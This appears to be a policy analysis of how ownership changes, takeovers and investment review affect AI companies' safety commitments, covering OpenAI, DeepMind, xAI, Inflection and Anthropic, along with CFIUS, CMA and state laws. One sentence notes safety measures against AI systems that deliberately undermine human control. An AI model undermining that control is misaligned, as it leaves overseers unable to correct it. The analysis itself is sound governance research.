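On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. According to CBS News, the company said it had not chosen a date and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation.

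Altman gave a different reason in September. He ruled out a 2026 listing, saying OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could cooperate (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI was by then aiming for 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Safety may have affected the decision, but the reports of a delay came before Altman's explanation, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI gave up money for safety.

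A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Public investors would buy a share in the profits and perhaps a vote on removing directors, but the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose what this arrangement could cost investors. They say OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a US public charity to list its shares. Full disclosure might also help the Foundation, because investors who had read in the prospectus that the Foundation could halt a profitable model would find it harder to claim later that it had misled them.

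### Whether the Foundation's control is real

The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argues that the Foundation's control is illusory, and the group's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the restructuring "impermissible". Evidence from the trial gives this view some support. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, played a 2024 podcast clip in which Altman appeared to accept former directors' claims that he had de facto control of the nonprofit's board. Altman still sits on that board, along with six people who are also directors of the company he runs.

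Not For Private Gain calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" over the December 2024 proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no control, but also says that the restructuring is "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It accepts that the power to appoint directors would be effectively meaningless if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. The two groups therefore disagree less about the structure than about how much legal powers are worth when their holders may not want to use them.

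The safety committee's power to stop a release is specific and written into agreements with two states, so Public Citizen's word "illusory" is too strong for it. If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue, which no official could have done under the original proposal. The criticism is stronger for the appointment power, because directors would have to use it against their own colleagues. In 2023, a board with fewer ties to management failed to make its dismissal of Sam Altman last.

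An attorney general would also need to know why the committee had approved a model. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI should have to record the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision. Without such records, it would be very hard to prove that commercial pressure had influenced a release.

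## Takeovers and mergers of whole AI companies

OpenAI made its 2025 safety commitments to two attorneys general, who can take it to court. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had no such officials to rely on when they sold their company to Google in 2014, so they wrote safety terms into the sale. Most of those terms no longer restrain Google, and nobody outside Google is known to have tried to enforce them.

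A sole owner can replace a company's directors, rewrite its charter and reassign its staff. Share classes and voting thresholds don't constrain such an owner, so a promise can survive a full takeover only if it is backed by a law or a contract with a third party.

### The terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google paid about $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, so it did not have to sell. This gave its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, some bargaining power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating.

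One result was a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted. It covered AGI, the human-level AI that DeepMind hoped to build. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it was created, and that Google could not take that control. Another source said DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. Neither company published the agreement or the members' names. By later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed.

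Google also promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work.

Both promises were hard to enforce. If Google broke the agreement, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, which owned all its shares and could choose the directors who acted for it. The founders might have been able to sue in their own names, if they had signed as individuals, but they now worked for Google and were waiting for money from the sale. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million, and a source told Hodson that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had delayed the founders' payouts by two years.

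The founders also had power that did not depend on a contract. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which did not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff used the same kind of power in 2023 when they threatened to quit. But DeepMind could not easily leave Google as a group, because it lost £282 million in 2017 and earned only £54 million from other Alphabet companies that year.

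### The health unit and the talks on independence

Google first absorbed part of DeepMind in November 2018. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health, whose Streams app was meant to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. In 2016 he had written that patients' data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Google then created its own health division, and five days later the public learned that DeepMind Health was moving into it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice.

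DeepMind told Hodson that each hospital's contract would move to Google only if the hospital agreed, and that the change did not let Google use patients' data for other products. The hospitals could therefore refuse to deal with Google but could not stop it from taking over the unit and its staff.

The independent panel reviewing the health unit had no such right of refusal. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was window-dressing. He had reportedly asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed; DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought the panel was stronger than Bracken believed because its members could speak publicly.

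Meanwhile, DeepMind's leaders sought more legal independence for the whole laboratory. They suggested a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. It had bought DeepMind outright and was still covering its losses, so giving up control made no financial sense. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

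Hassabis has since told his biographer that he at first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold even if the parties did not trust each other. Later he put his energy "into creating real trust", as quoted in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). He wanted to take part in the discussion when a safety question came up.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Google wanted to move faster after the success of ChatGPT. The merger made the 2014 terms much harder to apply because engineers from both laboratories now worked on the same Gemini models. A promise about DeepMind's technology could be read as covering nearly all of Google's AI or very little of it.

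### The promise on weapons

In 2018 Google made a broader promise of its own, publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and for surveillance that violates international norms. It called the principles "concrete standards" but said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a separate pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

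On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of banned uses. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*. Its main reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology that many organisations were building and that democracies needed to lead in a global competition. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Hassabis gave similar reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) and added that Google could help defend against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

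Two months later an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract. He replied, "Nothing's changed about our principles" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He was partly right, because the 2018 principles also weighed benefits against risks, but they had combined that test with outright bans that were now gone.

In spring 2026 Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had accepted that it "can't veto usage" and would modify its safety filters for the government. Turner had drafted a 25-page alternative with restrictions and oversight. He says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner also says he learned of the signing from a group chat. He resigned in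 June.

Turner concludes that Hassabis's place among the decision-makers produced no binding safeguard when one was most needed. He allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check because the contract is classified. An independent DeepMind might also have agreed to the contract. OpenAI, which had not been acquired, agreed to similar terms, as did xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".

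When Google announced that it was removing the weapons ban, it also introduced a stronger version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The new version added recommendations on protecting models from theft, a procedure for preventing misuse, and measures against AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google adopted these protections voluntarily and could remove them too.

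In August 2026, Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to a chair role. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily control and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) describes several engineers' fears that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Either way, a protection that depends on one person's influence can weaken when that person changes jobs.

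### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. It was a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report.

xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024, according to state records that CNBC obtained. This was about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The public did not learn of the change until August 2025, and xAI is not known to have explained it. Musk controlled the company, so no outside shareholder could stop him.

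Less than two weeks after that date, xAI and other developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August, about three months after its own deadline. The framework had numerical limits, though some were loose. For example, xAI could release a model that gave dishonest answers in just under half the cases on a benchmark called MASK.

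xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk said that xAI and X would benefit from combining their data, models and computing power, and that SpaceX could eventually put data centres in orbit. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control". Musk was on both sides of each deal, so neither had an independent seller who might have demanded safety terms, as Hassabis did in 2013.

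The second merger also left xAI's other shareholders with much smaller stakes in a larger company. It valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Someone who owned a tenth of xAI would have received SpaceX shares worth $25 billion, or 2% of the combined company.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes afterwards. Class A shares, which are sold to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves.

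Musk could sell a great many shares without losing control. Suppose he owned all the Class B shares and no others, and they made up a fraction *b* of the company. He would have a majority of all votes as long as

10*b* > 1 − *b*, or *b* > 1/11.

He would therefore need just over 9% of the company to win every general vote. Below that level, he would still choose most of the directors.

Musk is also SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, so decisions about Grok's safety ultimately rest with him. SpaceX has no known equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Even an outsider who bought every Class A share could not appoint a board majority to overrule him.

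There is little public information about xAI's safety staff. Many employees left in early 2026, and in March Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". A former employee told The Verge in February that safety was effectively dead as an organisation within xAI. That is one anonymous account, and xAI has not published how many people worked on safety before or after the merger. The departures began around the time of the merger, but the merger may not have caused them.

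The listing did force some disclosure. SpaceX warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could draw scrutiny from regulators and harm its reputation. It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, including any from complaints about sexualised images made by Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, so they now have a legal reason to ask about such risks.

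Investors' questions will mostly concern money. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out the staff departures and Musk's post about rebuilding xAI. It wanted to know whether SpaceX should reduce the value of xAI's assets in its accounts, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. If SpaceX accurately disclosed that a product was dangerous, investors would have little ground to sue, even if the product harmed other people.

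### Microsoft and Inflection

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that made a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him to head a new consumer AI division, along with his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees.

According to press reports at the time, Microsoft paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. It did not buy Inflection's shares. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, who kept their shares. The third co-founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on the boards of both companies.

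The result was close to a takeover, and Britain's competition authority later treated the deal as a merger. But the usual protections against an unwelcome owner would have had little effect. No Inflection shares changed hands, so there was no transfer for the board to refuse and no sale to trigger a right of first refusal. The employees were free to resign, and the company could license its models to whomever it liked.

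Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff four months earlier could have worked in much the same way. The OpenAI Foundation's right to approve a sale of the company or its assets does not cover this kind of deal today, because staff can resign without its approval and a non-exclusive licence leaves OpenAI owning its models. Anthropic's trust may have a similar gap. It has a right to notice of transfers of a model, but whether a licence counts as a transfer would depend on the exact wording.

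In July 2023 Inflection joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in making voluntary public commitments to the White House on AI safety. They included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and Inflection's public benefit purpose bound only its own directors.

None of these promises transferred with the staff. Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments, so the researchers joined a company with similar obligations on paper. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive and said it would adapt AI models for other companies instead of concentrating on its own chatbot. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise to publish a safety framework. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies that had published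 one, including Microsoft and xAI but not Inflection.

This may have done little harm, because a company that no longer trains frontier models has less need of a framework. But Inflection's commitments stayed with the company after most of the people they were meant to govern had left.

A buyer that acquires a laboratory this way can lose it if the researchers leave for another company. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, mainly to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Nolan reported that Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026.

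### Who could enforce the promises

The useful test for a promise made before a takeover is whether someone outside the buyer could enforce it afterwards.

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Outside the buyer? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Ethics Board would control DeepMind's AGI | DeepMind and perhaps its founders | No, they became Google's subsidiary and employees | The board lapsed |
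| No military use of DeepMind's technology | Probably the same parties | No | Google sells AI to armed forces |
| Hospital contracts would move to Google only by consent | Each hospital | Yes | Google needed each hospital's agreement |
| xAI would pursue a public benefit | xAI's shareholders, whom Musk controlled | No | xAI dropped the status by May 2024 |
| Inflection would test and secure its models | Nobody | No | Most staff left for Microsoft |

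The hospitals were the only outsiders with a contract, and the promise made to them was the narrowest. Google could keep it without giving up much, so the case is weak evidence that a buyer would respect an outsider's rights over something as valuable as Gemini.

DeepMind's military term would have been stronger if the founders had made a charity a party to the sale agreement, with the right to enforce the term in court and to refuse any change to it. Google would then have needed the charity's consent, or a judge's ruling that the term no longer applied, before selling Gemini to the Pentagon in 2025. The charity would also have needed access to information about Google's contracts to find out about such a deal.

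Google might have offered less for DeepMind on those terms, or decided not to buy it. A permanent ban could also have done harm. The 2014 promise covered intelligence work as well as weapons, so taken literally it would have stopped DeepMind from helping a spy agency detect a biological attack. Hassabis now considers some work of that kind a duty. An outsider with the power to approve exceptions could have allowed such work while still refusing autonomous weapons.

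Such a promise could miss some deals if it applied only to a change of control, as protections in contracts often do. A change of control is a transaction after which a different person or group can choose most of the board. That wording would have covered Google's purchase of DeepMind, but it might not have covered SpaceX's purchase of xAI, because Musk controlled both companies, or the Inflection deal, in which the shares did not change hands. A promise tied to the models and the people who train them would have covered all three.

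Turner wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. California has gone part of the way with a law that, since January 2026, has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. The duty applies to whoever develops the models, so a merger does not release Google or SpaceX from it. But a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

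## Government powers over who may buy

California's law binds any large developer of frontier models, but it gives the state no say in who owns one. Governments can block some sales, but their powers mostly cover those that might give a foreign buyer access to sensitive technology or give any buyer too much power over a market. Neither the United States nor Britain has a general law that lets an official block a sale because the buyer would weaken an AI company's safety policy.

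### Foreign investment review in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can set conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it bought. CFIUS has no authority over American buyers, so it does not review investments by Amazon, Google or Microsoft in American AI companies.

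The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not the holder uses it. Such matters include mergers, significant contracts and the dismissal of senior managers. The power can come from board seats, contracts, proxies or a "special share" as well as from ordinary votes. A foreigner who gained the power to direct Anthropic's Class F share would probably have control.

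The size of the stake matters less than the rights that come with it. In the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7% of the voting shares has control if it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and an investor with 9% has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats lacks control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. SoftBank has about 13% of OpenAI, and the Foundation appoints all the directors, so SoftBank probably lacks control by this test unless an unpublished contract gives it more rights.

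Since February 2020 the committee has also been able to review some investments that fall short of control. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces the rule. A stake of any size can qualify if it gives the foreign investor:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to the board;
- involvement in certain important decisions, other than by voting shares.

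This wider power covers only businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Critical technologies are largely those on US export-control lists, so an AI company's models count only if the lists cover them. The company may qualify more easily through personal data, because a great many people tell chatbots about their illnesses. According to the regulations on GovInfo, a business can qualify by holding identifiable health data on more than a million people.

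### A sovereign fund that buys 3%

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund buys 3% of Anthropic, about 540 million shares, for roughly $45 billion at the listing price. Assume that Anthropic qualifies because of the personal data it holds, and that the fund's country has no exemption.

| What the fund gets with its 3% | Can the committee review it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares and nothing else | No | The fund has neither control nor any of the listed rights |
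| Class A shares bought on Nasdaq as a passive investment | No | Voting shares does not count as involvement in decisions |
| Non-voting shares and financial reports | No | Financial results are not technical information |
| Non-voting shares and an observer's seat | Yes | The rule names observers |
| Non-voting shares and details of how a model was trained | Only if the model is a critical technology | The rule protects information needed to develop critical technologies |
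| Non-voting shares and a veto over dismissing the chief executive | Yes | The veto probably amounts to control |

The regulations include examples similar to two of these cases. In one, a foreign investor with a 4% stake, no votes and an observer's seat falls under review. In the other, an investor who buys 7% of the voting shares on the open market, solely as a passive investment, does not fall under review.

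The fund with an observer's seat would not always have to report its purchase. Filing is mandatory when a foreign investor gets at least 25% of the votes and a foreign government holds at least 49% of that investor. It can also be mandatory when the company makes critical technologies that it would need US permission to export to the investor. Otherwise filing is voluntary, although the committee can open a review itself. Mubadala's purchase of about 2.9% of Anthropic from FTX's estate would have fallen outside these rules if it was passive. Mubadala is not publicly known to have received a board seat or technical access.

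A foreign investor can also take part through a pooled fund. The investment is generally not subject to review if an American manager runs the fund and the investor cannot control the manager, influence the AI company's decisions or see its technical secrets. Much of the policing of SPVs therefore falls to the AI companies, through their own transfer restrictions.

An ordinary foreign loan to an American company is not reviewable on its own, but one that comes with board seats can be. MPower's lenders obtained the right to name most of its directors. If a foreign bank had lent on those terms, the committee could have treated the loan as a purchase of control.

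These rules give foreign funds a good reason to accept passive stakes, which limits their access to secrets and their say over management. The rules do much less to address a company's dependence on the same investor for more money. The listed rights don't cover that dependence, though they might cover an explicit deal about company decisions.

The process may soon be quicker for repeat investors. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that the Treasury plans to vet frequent filers in advance, starting in 2027. Vetting an investor once could work well for checking its ties to a hostile government, but the Treasury would learn less about what the investor might want from a particular AI company.

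### Competition authorities and AI partnerships

Before competition authorities can assess whether a deal would reduce competition, they have to establish that it counts as a merger. British law recognises three levels of control, which the law firm Macfarlanes lists as material influence, de facto control and legal control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one, provided the businesses are large enough.

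The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's dismissal and return. It did not formally open an inquiry until 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. It had reached similar results on Anthropic's two largest investors the year before.

| Partnership | Decision | Why it did not qualify |
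|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft already had material influence and had not moved up to de facto control |

The Microsoft decision may be the most useful of these for understanding OpenAI. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, years before it had an observer on the board. Further investment and computing contracts mattered legally only if they gave Microsoft the next level of control. The CMA also considered how the partnership kept changing during its investigation. Microsoft had loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing supply in January 2025, less than two months before the decision.

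Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that the decision concerned only the CMA's jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The Amazon decision is even less reassuring today. The turnover threshold rose from £70 million to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If only 1% of that came from Britain, that quarter's revenue alone would pass the new threshold.

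The CMA can also review deals that are not formally takeovers, as it did when Microsoft hired Inflection's staff. It cleared that deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. It was not required to consider whether Inflection's safety commitments would still cover the staff who had left.

### What the US Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the same three partnerships using its power to order companies to hand over information. It issued the orders in January 2024 and collected answers until September. Its staff published the results the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

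At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI company, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. These rights could let a cloud company influence an AI company without a vote or board seat, although the staff noted that the cloud companies had used them to varying degrees. The published version blacks out many details, including some of the subjects on which a cloud company could give its views.

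The staff also found that information sharing continued after a formal role ended. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024, a spokesperson said OpenAI would hold regular meetings with its partners and investors to discuss progress and strengthen cooperation on safety and security. In internal documents, some of the companies recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its AI partner outright, while others were less receptive.

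The report does not find that anyone broke the law, and a study of this kind does not require companies to change their contracts. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with only part of it (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later.

Even so, the study shows how an authority could investigate the pressure that suppliers put on AI companies, which outsiders can rarely see. Agency staff read the contracts and internal documents to look for effects on competition. The same method could establish whether a supplier had ever objected to a delayed release, though an agency would need a legal reason to ask.

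### Who has to disclose a stake

Anthropic's listing brought it under US securities law, which requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to file a public report. An investor who wants to influence the company must usually file within five business days and describe any plans to change the board, the charter or the business. An investor who wanted new directors to loosen the safety framework would have to disclose the plan for new directors, but might give only a vague reason.

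The rule does not cover some large stakes. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but they probably do not have to file because their Class N shares are non-voting. The prospectus disclosed their holdings anyway. The hypothetical fund that bought 3% of Anthropic on Nasdaq would have about 4.5% of the Class A shares, assuming there are 12 billion of them. That is below the threshold, so it would not have to file either. A large investment manager would still have to list the shares in a quarterly report, but it would not have to explain its intentions.

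New York will add its own disclosure duty on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a listed company must name only those who own at least 50%.

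OpenAI would therefore have to name the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank, and possibly Amazon, whose stake is close to 5%. Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would also have had to name FTX's estate, which owned nearly 8% until 2024. The Act does not define an "interest" in a company, so it is unclear whether Anthropic must list the co-founders' company, which has 50.1% of the general vote but no economic rights.

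The developer must refile its statement every two years, after a material change, or when a frontier model changes owners. The state can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. But the office that receives the statement cannot reject a new owner, and the Act does not clearly require it to publish the owners' names. California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their owners.

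### Whether the safety laws still apply after a sale

The two states' safety duties are otherwise much alike. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says they require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. These duties continue when a buyer acquires the company's shares, because the company remains the same legal person. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that breaks its own framework also commits a violation. The $3 million maximum equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

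A sale can bring a company under stricter rules. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue would be below that threshold on its own but could cross it if Google bought it.

The law is less clear when a model is sold without the company. New York's Act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A buyer that only ran a finished model it had bought might argue that it was not a developer and needed no safety framework. The requirement to file again when ownership of a model changes suggests the legislature expected such sales, but it does not settle whether the buyer takes on the seller's other duties.

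A new owner can also rewrite the company's framework. New York has the same 30-day publication rule as California. Its law specifies the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the developer tests for catastrophic risks and responds to them, but it sets no minimum standard for when to withhold a model. If the old framework required outside testers to approve each release and the new owner replaced this with an internal review, the company would have to publish and explain the change, but could then lawfully follow the weaker rule.

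### Could an authority block a buyer over safety?

CFIUS probably comes closest. A foreign buyer that planned to remove Claude's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons could threaten national security, so the president might have grounds to block the purchase. It would be harder to justify blocking a buyer that only wanted shorter testing before each release. The committee would need evidence of the buyer's intentions, and it could not stop an American buyer with the same plan.

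The committee can also approve a purchase with conditions that last for years. In 2025 Nippon Steel got permission to buy U.S. Steel after agreeing to give the US government a "golden share", which carries vetoes over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could stop a new foreign owner from weakening its testing rules, but the government would then decide when to enforce or waive them.

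Britain's National Security and Investment Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Anyone who wants more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work in Britain needs the government's approval first. Google's purchase of DeepMind predated the Act and would probably need approval today. The government can block or restrict a purchase only if it finds a risk to national security. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary, describes uncertainty about which capabilities ministers will insist that Britain controls.

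Competition law might offer another argument, because authorities can object to a merger that would make products worse or more expensive. If two AI companies had competed for hospitals' business by offering safer models, a merger could remove their reason to keep improving safety. But this argument would apply only if the buyer was a competitor and customers valued the safety in question. Hospitals care whether a model gives dangerous medical advice, but may pay little extra for one that is harder to use in a cyberattack elsewhere.

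US bank regulators have a more direct power. They can stop someone from taking control of a bank over concerns about that person's competence, experience or integrity. New York has put its new AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already examines people who want to take over the state's banks and insurers. The RAISE Act lets the office require more information from AI developers but does not let it apply a similar test to their buyers.

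In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that securing AI companies should be a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Protecting a model from theft fits into existing law more easily than judging whether its owner is careful enough. A buyer that guards its models well but releases them too soon could pass even a thorough security review.

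Officials could also misuse a power to judge buyers on safety by turning it against companies they disliked. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused terms that other developers accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026 after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. The government did both without needing to change who owned Anthropic. If it could also veto shareholders, it might reject a cautious investor and approve one that would accept the Pentagon's terms.

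The attorneys general of California and Delaware have some power over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but they have no comparable role at Anthropic or SpaceX. In most sales, therefore, the company or the selling shareholder decides whether a buyer can be trusted with safety.

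## Whether a buyer's identity changes safety commitments

Turning a buyer away protects safety only if that buyer would have changed the company's safety commitments. Most investors in Anthropic and OpenAI have had few votes or none, so it is unclear whether any of them could. Even so, Anthropic treated buyers' identity as important when it reportedly kept Saudi bidders out of the sale of FTX's stake in the company, and governments do the same when they screen some foreign buyers.

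### Three explanations

Suppose a pension fund and a rival AI developer each offer to buy 3% of an AI company in non-voting shares, with no side agreements. There are three plausible views of what would follow.

One possibility is that the buyer's identity matters directly. Managers might want to please a pension fund because they hope it will invest again, or a rival because the company also buys its chips. If so, the company's safety policy would develop differently depending on which of them bought the shares, even though either would have the same legal rights.

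Another view is that only contracts and voting rights matter. If so, neither buyer would affect safety policy, which would change only when somebody gained a vote, a veto or a licence. A supplier with a strong contract and no shares could matter more than either buyer.

Companies may also choose investors who already accept their policies. A company might sell to a pension fund that seemed content with its safety policy and turn away a rival. There would then be few disputes, because the company had selected investors who agreed with it, not because of anything the investors did afterwards. Disputes would start only if the company changed its policies or needed money too badly to be selective.

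All three can be partly true, but none of them covers one kind of pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capital behind AI companies as a whole "bets on speed", so it will not let them slow down. If this is right, comparing one buyer with another would miss most of the pressure, because nearly every buyer applies it.

### Share deals and safety policies since 2023

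Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. The table lists the main revisions to these frameworks alongside the large changes in ownership or funding that were nearest in time. It also includes two sets of safety promises that the companies made outside their frameworks.

| Date | Ownership or funding | Safety policy | Reason the company gave |
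|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion (25th) | First policy, with a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind (19th) | Safeguards should keep pace with capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2024 | FTX's estate sells its stake (March to May); Amazon commits another $4 billion (22 November) | Version 2.0 makes the rules more flexible (15 October) | Lessons from the first year |
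| Anthropic, March 2025 | Lightspeed leads a $3.5 billion round (3rd) | Version 2.1 adds and divides danger thresholds (31st) | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion round, with Abu Dhabi's MGX among the lead investors (12th) | Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause (24th) | Pausing alone would not help while rivals continued |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Company prepares to list its shares | Promise of permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators | The industry must slow down |
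| OpenAI, December 2023 | Staff tender at $86 billion is pending | First framework (18th) | Research on catastrophic risks had fallen behind |
| OpenAI, spring 2025 | SoftBank agrees to invest up to $40 billion (31 March) | Second version stops tracking persuasion as a risk and allows looser safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them (15 April) | To concentrate on the most severe risks and respond to rivals |
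| OpenAI, October 2025 | Foundation and Microsoft receive stakes of about 26% and 27% | Safety commitments to two attorneys general | To settle their reviews of the restructuring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Altman rules out a listing that year | Same promise on evaluators as Anthropic | Altman agreed with Amodei's proposal |

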